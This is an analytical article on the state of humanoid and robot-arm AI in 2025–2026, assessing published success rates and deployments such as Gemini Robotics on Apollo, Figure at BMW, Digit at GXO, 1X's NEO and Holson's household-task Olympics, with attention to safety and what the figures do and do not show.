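This distinction helps in interpreting the claim on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, that version 2 can do tasks absent from its training. A report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* is more cautious. It says the company trained the model for the demonstrated tasks with teleoperation, video examples and simulation, and that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Both can be right if the untrained tasks are fairly simple or resemble trained ones.

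Gemini Robotics 1.5 beat the company's earlier models on all three robots in tests of new tasks in new environments. The comparison on Franka and Apollo somewhat favors the new model, because the older one was trained on less data. Over 90 percent of the test runs during development took place in simulation, but the reported comparisons used real robots, with the team alternating models on the same machine.

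### What Apollo could do in July 2026

The figures for version 2 are more useful because they are broken down by task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects them from Google DeepMind's charts. Apollo used two types of hand in these tests. One, the SharpaWave, has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom.

| Task | Hands | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
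| Picking up from a shelf | Inspire | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | Inspire | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | Inspire | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | SharpaWave | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | SharpaWave | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | SharpaWave | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | SharpaWave | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | SharpaWave | 32% |

All five SharpaWave success rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts at each task. If so, Apollo unscrewed the bulb 23 times and screwed it in 9 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The other three tasks would have had 8, 10 and 11 successes, which are too close for their order in the table to mean much.

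Humanoid Guide doesn't explain why removing a bulb is so much easier than fitting one, but the socket's support may be the reason. A hand can't keep turning in one direction, so it has to let go after each twist, turn back and grip again. During removal, the socket holds the bulb straight each time the fingers let go, until the last turn, so a clumsy twist only wastes a second or two.

To fit a bulb, the robot first has to line up the base with the socket, often while its own fingers block the view. If the bulb is tilted, the threads jam or don't catch. If the robot lets go before they catch, the bulb may fall out. A fitted bulb also has only one correct final position, whereas a robot unscrewing a bulb can succeed with it at almost any angle in its hand. Fitting and unscrewing take nearly the same finger movements, so they would look about equally skilful on video.

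A rubbish bag is hard to handle because it changes shape whenever the robot pulls on it, so each small error changes what the next movement has to do. To seal a ziplock bag, the robot has to press two thin strips together along their whole length, and a gap of a centimetre can mean failure. The plastic is also often transparent, which probably makes the strips hard to see.

With the Inspire hands, the floor was the hardest place to pick things up from. Apollo has to bend or crouch and keep its balance while reaching, and its legs may get in the way. The difference between the shelf and the table could easily be noise. Those two percentages would fit 29 and 26 successes out of 38 attempts, for example.

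The two-armed Franka robot, which stays in one place and uses simple grippers, succeeded at general picking and placing only 74.2 percent of the time, so legs and complicated hands don't explain all the failures.

These rates show that the model can handle a wide range of tasks with moderate reliability. They are far too low for most paid work, but a company that publishes a 32 percent success rate gives outsiders much more information than one that releases only a video of a successful attempt. Independent testing would be even more informative. Google offers the ER model to developers generally, but the VLA only to selected partners.

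### The 200 tasks of Gemini Robotics 2.5

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the November version as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous baseline's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

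These are relative gains. If the older model succeeded 40 percent of the time, a 30 percent gain would mean the new model succeeds 52 percent of the time, and a 100 percent gain would mean 80 percent. A doubled success rate can still be low, and readers can't work out the new model's average success rate from the range. 智东西 also gives before-and-after rates for seven tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Version 2.5 |
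| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvements are large, and some are well above the 30 to 100 percent range. The success rate on the cup task rose by about 160 percent in relative terms, so the range presumably describes averages over groups of tasks, with these seven among the most improved.

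A model may score zero on a task like closing a toolbox because it is clumsy, or because its training contained nothing similar. The jump to 93 percent would be evidence of better general skill in the first case, but in the second it could come mostly from new demonstrations of that task. That would show that the model learns well, but it would be little evidence of how the model does on tasks it hasn't practised. 智东西 doesn't report which tasks either model had trained on.

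The July and November figures also cannot safely be treated as one trend. In July, Apollo succeeded at its dustpan task 32 percent of the time, but the November baseline never succeeded at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, so the robot, the tools or the baseline model must have differed. Google DeepMind tests its VLA on both Apollo and Franka, so some of the 200 tasks may not have involved a humanoid.

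In Google DeepMind's own results, the model folded a pair of trousers in two attempts out of five, a task most adults can do nearly every time. This contradicts, as a general description, the claim on the company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had described human-level dexterity as something the company was still working towards, which was more accurate and probably still is.

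Google DeepMind now also uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to help train the robot. The model builds a simulated copy of a real scene from images, then generates thousands of variations for the robot to train on alongside real demonstrations. It also analyses videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong and tests possible fixes. This could make it much cheaper to teach each new task. It also makes it harder to establish that a task is unpractised, because the robot may have rehearsed thousands of versions of a scene that no person demonstrated.

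Another addition adjusts the robot's movements as it works to keep it away from hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people. It doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how safe it is to stand beside the robot.

### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

The highest-profile result for version 2.5 came from tests that Google DeepMind, Apptronik and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz ran on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) and Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026). The success rate was 96 percent, with the ER model keeping track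 of the order and the VLA moving the arms and hands.

This task is close to the parts sequencing that Hyundai plans for Atlas in 2028, so a proof of concept on real lines in 2026 is a notable step. Loose brackets lie at all angles and on top of each other, and the robot has to find a grip on each one, which a fixed script could not do.

The task was also narrow, and the model was specially trained for it. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real lines. The small drop is good evidence that the model's skill transferred from the practice setting to the factory. But the 96 percent figure is for a version fine-tuned for this job, so it doesn't predict how the general model would do at the next workstation.

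凤凰网 points out that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how quickly the line needed the parts. 智东西's longer account doesn't give the number of human interventions either. The 96 percent could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000, and the first would be much weaker evidence. Speed matters because even a robot that sorts every bracket correctly can't keep the line supplied if cars arrive faster than it fills the containers.

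### What 96 percent would mean over a shift

A reader quoted by 智东西 remarked that on an assembly line, the 4 percent of attempts that fail are what matter. How much they matter depends on what Google DeepMind counted as one success. If it counted each pick, and the picks are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, so only about two in three containers of ten brackets would be filled without a failed pick. A robot making one pick a minute for eight hours would fail at about 19 of its 480 picks.

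The 96 percent could instead refer to whole containers, or to brackets that reached the right place after a second try. The next table shows all three cases, again assuming ten brackets per container and 480 brackets per shift.

| What counts as one success | First tries that succeed | Containers with no errors | Brackets that go wrong in a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pick, first try | 96% | 66% | About 19 |
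| One bracket, with a second try allowed | 80% | 66% | About 19, after 96 failed first tries |
| One full container, no retries | 99.6% | 96% | About 2 |

The same headline figure could therefore describe a robot that misses one bracket in five on its first try or a robot that misses one in 250. No one can tell which robot was in the factory unless Google DeepMind publishes the figure's unit.

Failures are also unlikely to be fully independent. Tangled brackets at the bottom of a bin might cause several misses in a row. If failures were independent, the 19 errors would spoil about 16 of the shift's 48 containers, but if they all came in clumps, they could spoil as few as two. Clumped failures would be much easier for a factory to manage, especially if workers could predict them and refill the bin.

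The robot loses a few seconds when the ER model detects a dropped bracket. If a wrong bracket goes undetected, it reaches the car, where a worker has to find the mistake. If a person had to correct all 19 errors, they would have to step in about every 25 minutes. One worker might manage that for a single robot, but with ten robots they would have to step in about every two and a half minutes.

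## Humanoids in paid work and in homes: Digit, Figure and NEO

Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how long Apollo's trial at Mercedes-Benz lasted. Two other humanoids, Agility's Digit and a robot from Figure AI, have each done one job at a customer's site for months, and their makers have published some totals from that work. Digit moves plastic containers in warehouses, and Figure's robot loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in 2025. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a third humanoid, NEO, to households, with human operators as part of the service. Months of work can show what a video can't, such as which joint breaks first and whether the customer keeps paying.

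### Digit and the totes

The logistics company GXO runs a warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Wheeled robots bring plastic totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. GXO began with a pilot in late 2023, when Digit was "a little slow", according to TTNews' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility*. In June 2024, GXO signed a multi-year agreement for a "small fleet" of unspecified size, according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*.

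GXO pays for the robots as a service instead of buying them. The service includes Agility Arc, software that times each handover between the wheeled robots, Digit and the conveyor. This leaves much of the risk with Agility, since a breakdown is its problem as well as the warehouse's. The companies announced the deal without giving a price.

By 20 November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). If the count began with the 2024 agreement, that averages about 270 totes per weekday, which a single robot moving one tote a minute would finish in four and a half hours. Digit did real work over a long period, but probably at a slow rate for a warehouse. The company gives no error rate and no count of human interventions. A year later, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit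 humanoid robots expand* (2026) still gave the total as more than 100,000, so it is unclear whether the pace has improved.

Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, which is a lot for a humanoid. The figure covers all its customer programmes and operations, so it can't be combined with the Flowery Branch tote count to calculate how fast the robots work there. The company works in nine customer facilities, including sites of the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

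Judging by Agility's revenue, most of this work still seems to be small in scale. The company took in about $1.8 million in 2025, roughly the yearly pay of 40 warehouse workers at $45,000 each, and had an operating loss of $140 million. It has since reported more than $300 million in multi-year orders for its next model, Digit 5, but these depend on Agility meeting contractual milestones and specifications. The orders are therefore better evidence of what customers hope for than of what Digit can do.

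Agility calls Digit a general-purpose humanoid but defines the term by the robot's two legs, two arms and torso. Agility's evidence of "real-world generalization" is that Digit puts totes on a conveyor and also stacks them on the floor. These are two versions of one job with one kind of object. Totes are also about the easiest thing in a warehouse to pick up, because they are rigid, nearly identical and made for carrying.

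The building's setup also makes Digit's job easier. Other machines bring the totes to Digit and take them away, and software signals when they will arrive. Until now, Digit has also worked in a separate cell, away from employees. It therefore encounters few of the things that might cause a robot to make mistakes in a busy warehouse.

### What Figure's robot did at BMW

Figure AI announced an agreement with BMW in January 2024, and its robot first spent several weeks at the Spartanburg plant in South Carolina that summer. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW.

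BMW described a much smaller deployment. Its spokesperson told Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at any given time, practising with parts outside production hours. Sometime in March, a single robot began doing the same limited task in live production. At the end of that month, Adcock posted a video of a robot loading metal parts while a second one stood idle beside it. BMW wouldn't say what the second robot was for.

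The dispute went on into the summer. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) reports that Adcock threatened to sue a publication over its coverage. When asked at a conference in June whether the BMW relationship was a pilot or had commercial value, he talked about the technical benefits of having robots on a factory floor.

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published in November 2025, reports that the Figure 02 robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, within 5 millimetres of the right position and in about 2 seconds. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts.

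BMW Group later gave the same figures for parts, hours and cars in a press release. This is some evidence for them, because BMW had publicly contradicted Figure a year earlier. But both companies may well have used the same logs, and BMW was by then promoting its own robotics programme. Adcock's February 2025 description was still wrong when he gave it, although the later totals show that the robot went on to do a good deal of production work.

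Figure had set three targets for the job. It published the targets but not whether the robot met them.

| Measure | Target | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, of which 37 for loading | None |
| Placement accuracy | All three parts right in over 99% of cycles, each shift | None |
| Human interventions | None per shift | None |
| Hardware failures | No figure given | "Minimal"; the forearm failed most often |

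The totals allow a rough check on the first row. Each cycle loads three parts, so 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, or one per car. Dividing 1,250 hours by 30,000 gives 150 seconds a cycle, well above the 84 seconds required. The totals therefore don't show that the robot kept up, but they don't prove it was too slow either, because the hours may include time spent waiting for the line and early cycles may have been slower than later ones.

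The accuracy target is also less strict than it looks. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that got 99 percent of them right would misload about four times a shift. Unless the robot could notice and fix each mistake itself, a person would have to step in, and it would miss the target of zero interventions. Figure says it logged every intervention at BMW, so it presumably knows how many there were.

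The 1,250 hours suggest about six months of full use, since they equal 125 ten-hour weekday shifts. Figure says the deployment lasted eleven months and BMW says ten, but Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime". The remaining months were presumably testing and part-time work. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. If they shared the hours equally, each ran for only about 625 hours, which matters for judging wear.

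Even so, only sustained work produces this kind of information. Heat and the need to pack three degrees of freedom into a small space made the forearm the weakest part of the robot. Figure responded by removing a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model, Figure 03.

BMW made the job easier by choosing its body shop, which was already highly automated and whose staff were used to new machines. It also added more barriers and partitions and improved 5G coverage, changes that BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) lists among the results of the pilot. The same page says the robot has "absolute precision", which is impossible for any machine, and gives no measurement of its precision.

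### From sheet metal to sorting

Figure 03 started a different job at Spartanburg in June 2026. Like Apollo in the Mercedes-Benz trial, it does parts sequencing, moving unsorted parts from large containers to a trolley (BMW Group, 2026).

The new task requires better perception than loading sheet metal did, because the parts lie loose. The robot also has to grip with both hands while moving its feet, then pull a heavy cart. Figure uses a vision-language-action model called Helix 02 for all of this. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that its journalists watched the robot sort parts on site. Their outside account is useful, but they published no count of attempts or errors.

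Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* says the work demonstrates that general-purpose physical AI "can master the cognitive and dexterous tasks" that have held back factory logistics, but it calls this a first demonstration and gives no performance figures. BMW's spokesperson was more careful, telling the trade magazine Automotive Logistics for *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that the aim for now is to validate the application and gain experience. The spokesperson gave no target number of robots. A Figure 03 runs for four to five hours on a charge, so a second robot has to take over while the first recharges.

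### Why walking robots work behind barriers

In a dangerous situation, an ordinary robot arm can simply cut the power and lock its joints, but a walking robot needs powered motors to stay upright. If somebody presses the emergency stop while the robot is mid-step, it will probably fall over, possibly onto that person.

Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands about 1.81 metres tall. Suppose its centre of mass is a metre above the floor. The energy released in a fall is then

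E = mgh ≈ 129 × 9.8 × 1 ≈ 1,300 joules,

about the same as a 13-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. If the robot toppled stiffly, like a pole hinged at its feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), where L is its height. That comes to about 7.3 metres a second, or 26 kilometres an hour. It could fall in any direction, so the danger zone is a circle at least 1.8 metres in radius, and larger if the robot is holding something out in front of it.

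A robot can also hurt someone without falling, because motors that can lift a heavy box can swing an empty arm very fast. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure has denied the allegations and said it dismissed him for poor performance. Whatever the court decides about his dismissal, a strong, human-sized machine can seriously injure people, and the question is how reliably its makers can prevent that.

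Safety standards don't yet fully cover walking robots. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, mostly concerns machines that stay put when they stop. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until it is finished, a factory that wants a walking robot has to do more of the work of showing that the robot is safe, and the easiest way to do that is to put up a barrier. At Spartanburg, for example, BMW involves its occupational safety experts early in deciding how much space to leave around the robots.

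Barriers take up a lot of floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind separate walls of 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the cells would cover about 2,800 square metres. Barriers also limit the work a robot can do, because a robot in a cell can't hand a part to a person or fetch something from an aisle that people use.

Agility designed Digit 5 to do without them. Sensors detect a person nearby, lights and sounds warn that the robot is about to move, and a safety controller separate from the main software can make it step away, stop or sit down. Sitting is a sensible solution to the emergency-stop problem because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and lets it stay still without balancing. The controller is on board, so it works even if the network fails.

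This only helps if the robot starts early enough. Suppose it needs two seconds to sit, and a worker is walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second. The robot has to start sitting when the worker is nearly five metres away to be down before the worker comes within 1.8 metres. In a busy aisle, it might spend much of its shift sitting down. Agility could shorten the distance by making the robot sit faster or by predicting where people are going, but the predictions would sometimes be wrong.

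Koetsier (2026) announced the robot in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, under a headline promising no more safety cages. That promise was premature, since MoveTheNeedle.news describes safe work around people as still a development objective. The first customers are due to get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, and general sales are planned for the end of that year. Agility claimed in 2025 that its deployments were "actively proving the viability of safe human-robot teaming", but those robots worked in cells, out of people's reach. The deployments could therefore provide evidence that the cells were safe, but little evidence about teamwork.

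Wheels avoid part of the problem. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines with wheels. For its first humanoid pilot in Germany, at its Leipzig plant, BMW chose AEON, a robot from the Swiss-based Hexagon Robotics with wheels in place of feet. It weighs 60 kilograms, less than half as much as Digit 5. BMW wants to try it on several jobs, in battery assembly and in making exterior parts, so a robot that doesn't walk may still be able to do varied work.

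### NEO and its remote operators

A household can't put its robot behind a partition. 1X opened orders for NEO, a robot for homes, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is much lighter than Digit 5, at about 30 kilograms, and has a soft covering and joints moved by motor-driven tendons. By the same calculation as for Digit 5, it would release about a fifth as much energy in a fall. This makes a fall less dangerous, though a toddler at the bottom of the stairs would still be at risk.

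Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal, tried NEO before the launch. A 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do in person. NEO took a little over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby refrigerator and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. At that speed, a load of 40 dishes would take more than an hour. 1X gave her a video of NEO opening a door on its own.

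The slow dishwashing is better evidence about NEO's hardware and controls than about artificial intelligence, because a competent person was making all the decisions. It suggests that the robot's hands, its sense of touch and the operator's view limited NEO. A perfect policy on the same robot might be faster because it wouldn't have to work through a headset, but it would still have to use the same fingers.

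1X openly marketed its remote operators as part of the product, whereas Tesla hid its operators at its 2024 party. If NEO can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee does it by controlling the robot remotely, and 1X uses the recordings to train the robot. Owners have to approve the sessions, can mark parts of the home as off limits, and can have the software blur people in the operator's view. 1X also told Stern that it wouldn't let NEO handle anything hot, heavy or sharp, which rules out a lot of cooking.

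This gives the customer a robot with a wide range of skills from the first day, though most of those skills are the operator's. At an assumed $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 33 hours of remote work, or just over an hour a day, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot. 1X therefore has a strong financial reason to make NEO more independent, and a reason to ration remote sessions if progress is slow.

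Stern's review describes a prototype from the autumn of 2025, before any customer had a NEO. 1X planned to start deliveries in the United States in 2026 and expected NEO to do most chores itself by then, if not always well. In January 2026 the company described a method in which a model generates a video of NEO doing the requested task, and a second network computes the movements that would produce it. This could let the robot attempt chores that no operator has demonstrated. To judge how well the method has worked in homes, outsiders would need to know what share of NEO's working time still involves an operator, and how often owners give up and finish the job themselves.

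### Two readings of narrow work

The three robots combine breadth and independence in quite different ways.

| Robot | Work | Help from the site | Who measured it | Help from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit at GXO | Moving totes | Separate cell; machines deliver and remove totes | Agility and GXO | Number of interventions unpublished |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading three sheet-metal parts | Barriers, 5G, an already automated hall | Figure; BMW repeated the totals | Number of interventions unpublished |
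| NEO before launch | Various household chores | An ordinary home layout | A journalist, over a short visit | An operator for everything she saw |

Supporters of these deployments see narrow work as the normal first step towards general use, just as a new employee starts with one job. The robot earns some money, its weak parts fail where engineers can study them, and the recordings help train it for the next task. As Diez puts it, "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Some evidence supports this view. Figure went from loading sheet metal to sorting mixed parts in under a year, and BMW found that the move from laboratory to production line went faster than expected. In Toyota Research Institute's study, a model already trained on many tasks needed fewer demonstrations to learn a new one.

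Sceptics can answer that these companies got reliability by giving up generality. Digit and Figure 02 worked where people had already removed most of the surprises that a general-purpose robot has to handle. A robot learns very little from its hundred-thousandth tote that it didn't learn from the first ten thousand. Digit's main job at GXO hasn't changed since the 2023 pilot. If a job is narrow enough for a humanoid to do reliably today, a conventional machine could often do it too, probably for less.

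The sceptics describe the robots now at work more accurately, but both readings predict a narrow first job, so current work doesn't settle how the robots will develop. The readings differ about the fifth or tenth job. If experience carries over, each new job should take less time, fewer demonstrations and less rebuilding of the site than the one before, and the robot should still be able to do its old jobs. Otherwise, each job will be another engineering project of about the same size.

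We can't yet use Figure's change of job to decide between them, because the company replaced the robot, its hands and its wrists at the same time and hasn't said how much training the sorting took. GXO plans to put Digit into warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee from early 2027, starting with the current model. If the robots move totes there too, a quick start would show that Digit copes with a new building. The planned uses for Digit 5 are a better test of breadth, because they include unloading pallets, tending machines and assembling kits of parts. Agility would need to report how long each task took to teach and how often people still had to help.

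## Household dexterity: the Humanoid Olympics and the argument about touch

In September 2025, the American roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of chores for robots. Robot makers and their customers had agreed on Digit's work with totes and Figure's with sheet metal, but no robot company had chosen Holson's tasks. He had been disappointed by the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where robots boxed and played football, because he thought people mainly want robots to do housework. He set fifteen tasks in five events, with bronze, silver and gold medals in each, and filmed himself doing them in a silver bodysuit.

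To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. It could have wheels, but a machine built for a single task, such as peeling oranges, didn't count.

### Why an outsider's list is better evidence

A company that picks its own tasks can pick them after finding out which ones its robot can do. Suppose a model can learn one household task in five. If the company tries fifty tasks and posts videos of the ten that worked, viewers see ten successes out of ten. The same model should manage about three tasks on a list of fifteen that an outsider published beforehand.

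Holson's list was probably harder than a random one, because he looked for tasks that current methods couldn't handle. Most developers trained robots by imitation learning from teleoperated demonstrations, and he saw four weaknesses in this approach. Operators couldn't feel the forces at the robots' wrists, and they could do little with the fingers except open and close them. The robots also had no useful sense of touch, and he guessed from videos that they were accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. Folding a towel requires none of the abilities they lacked, but spreading peanut butter seemed to require a feel for force, and using a key seemed to require precision and dexterous fingers.

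Teams in the contest know the tasks in advance and can train on them for as long as they like, so a medal is evidence that a model can learn a chore, which is a weaker claim than that it can do an unfamiliar one. Teams need only one good video to win a medal, however many attempts failed first, and they don't have to report the tasks they gave up on.

Holson expected robots to win some bronze medals within a month or two, and the hardest medals to take a year or a year and a half, but he thought one task, hanging up a dress shirt, was three to ten years away. IHMC Robotics, a research laboratory in Florida, won the first bronze in October 2025 with a robot that took 18 seconds to go through a door with a round knob.

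### Physical Intelligence's attempt

Physical Intelligence is an American company that develops general-purpose models for controlling many kinds of robot. It released its first, π0, in October 2024. The company said that robots running its next model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms they had never been in. On 22 December 2025, about three months after Holson's challenge, it published its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*.

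The robots were arms with pincer grippers, not humanoids. The arms were fixed in place for some tasks and on a mobile base for others. Engineers used demonstrations of each chore to fine-tune a model based on π0.6. Most chores needed less than nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out needed about eight.

The company completed ten tasks within the rules. It also peeled an orange, but used a metal tool, which the rules forbid. The table shows the standings in early 2026, based on the medals that Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* listed as unclaimed at the time.

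| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Round-knob push door (IHMC) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, in an easier form) |
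| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange without tools (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Holson had wanted the robot to take keys that someone dropped into its hand and line up the right one without putting it down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and could use both grippers to turn it round. Holson still offers a medal for doing it with one hand.

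Ten of fifteen tasks in three months is a very good result for a list designed to be too hard. But the policies were much less reliable than the videos might suggest. On average, they succeeded 52 percent of the time and completed 72 percent of a task. Physical Intelligence gives no rates for individual tasks, so each may have worked about half the time, or some may have nearly always worked while others nearly always failed. The company says it could have raised the rates with more effort, since most of the work went into collecting data.

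It also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had no previous training on robot data. That model never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way on average. Training on text and pictures was evidently not enough preparation, at least with so few demonstrations.

The difference is much larger than in Toyota Research Institute's study, where specialists trained from scratch often did about as well as fine-tuned models. One likely reason is that a few hours of data are too little to teach a large network both how to move a robot and how to do a difficult chore. A team with ten times as much data might have found a smaller difference.

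### Attempts in 2026

In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era announced that it had beaten Physical Intelligence at three of the tasks, a claim GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) carried on 10 April. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that the company's robot used a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence. After training on 120 examples, it turned a sock inside out in 64 seconds, compared with 176.

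Peeling an orange is the most interesting of the three. Xingdong Era says its robot did it by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, whereas Physical Intelligence's robot needed 2 minutes 46 seconds and a tool. If so, Xingdong Era's robot completed one of the three gold or silver tasks that nobody had yet claimed. However, the announcement gives times and numbers of examples but no success rates, and Holson does not appear to have confirmed the result.

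By then Holson had published fifteen harder tasks. Several, such as catching a thrown egg, driving in a nail and throwing a yo-yo, require speed, which the first set didn't. Some readers had complained that the robots in the cleaning videos just waved a sponge around, so he added a ketchup spill that the robot has to clean up without leaving any residue. The hardest task is putting a cover on a duvet, for which the robot gets 46 minutes. He also stopped requiring videos at normal speed, because companies kept speeding them up.

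Some evidence supports the choice of new tasks. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported in August that humanoids at a sporting event broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six. He had changed his mind about what a robot could be taught, but he still considers reliability and safety the biggest obstacles. A policy that turns one sock inside out might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and he estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. A chore that took nine hours of demonstrations would then need about 90 hours for one step and 900 for two. A laboratory could collect that much data for a few chores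 but would struggle to for hundreds, unless practice at one chore helps with the next.

### Brooks's argument

Three months before Physical Intelligence's result, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that this kind of training would not produce dexterity. Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT and has spent decades building robots, including humanoids. He works with Holson at Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, also cited Holson's tasks as examples of what humanoids would need to do. His main argument goes like this:

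1. Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data. Humanoid companies expect them to learn dexterity the same way.
2. In all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form based on human perception or language. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies. Image networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models split English into about 50,000 kinds of word and word fragment.
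3. Engineers could do this because people already knew how to record sound, pictures and language and send them to someone else. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch and on sensing force.
5. Most robot training records little or nothing of either. Tesla had moved towards filming its workers, and Figure had just announced that it would train robots on first-person video of people.
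6. More data of this kind will therefore not produce human dexterity.

Brooks supports the fourth step with research on the human hand. The hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some kinds respond to gentle indentation, and others to the tiny vibrations an object makes when it begins to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

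He also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers have numbed her fingertips, she takes about four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and fumbling with one before she finally lights it.

Brooks's second objection is that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. The policies they train usually map what a robot senses now to what it should do now. He suspects that people follow a plan for the task and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot would need to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

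### Where the argument is weak

The second step is right that engineers used such preparation, but that doesn't show learning would have failed without it. Image-labelling networks have since come to depend less on built-in visual structure. Experts have also been wrong before about which missing signal would stop a machine from learning. Brooks acknowledges that language models became fluent without any experience of the world outside language, which nearly everyone had expected them to need.

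The numbed fingertips are also weaker evidence than they first seem. The woman had learned to strike matches with feeling in her fingers, then suddenly lost it. A robot that never had touch could learn to rely on something else from the start. She also still lit the match in roughly 28 seconds, well inside the ten-to-one time limit in Holson's contest, so the video mostly shows a loss of speed. When a reader asked Brooks whether robots could be useful at a third of human speed, he replied that his argument was about whether they could learn the tasks at all, not about speed.

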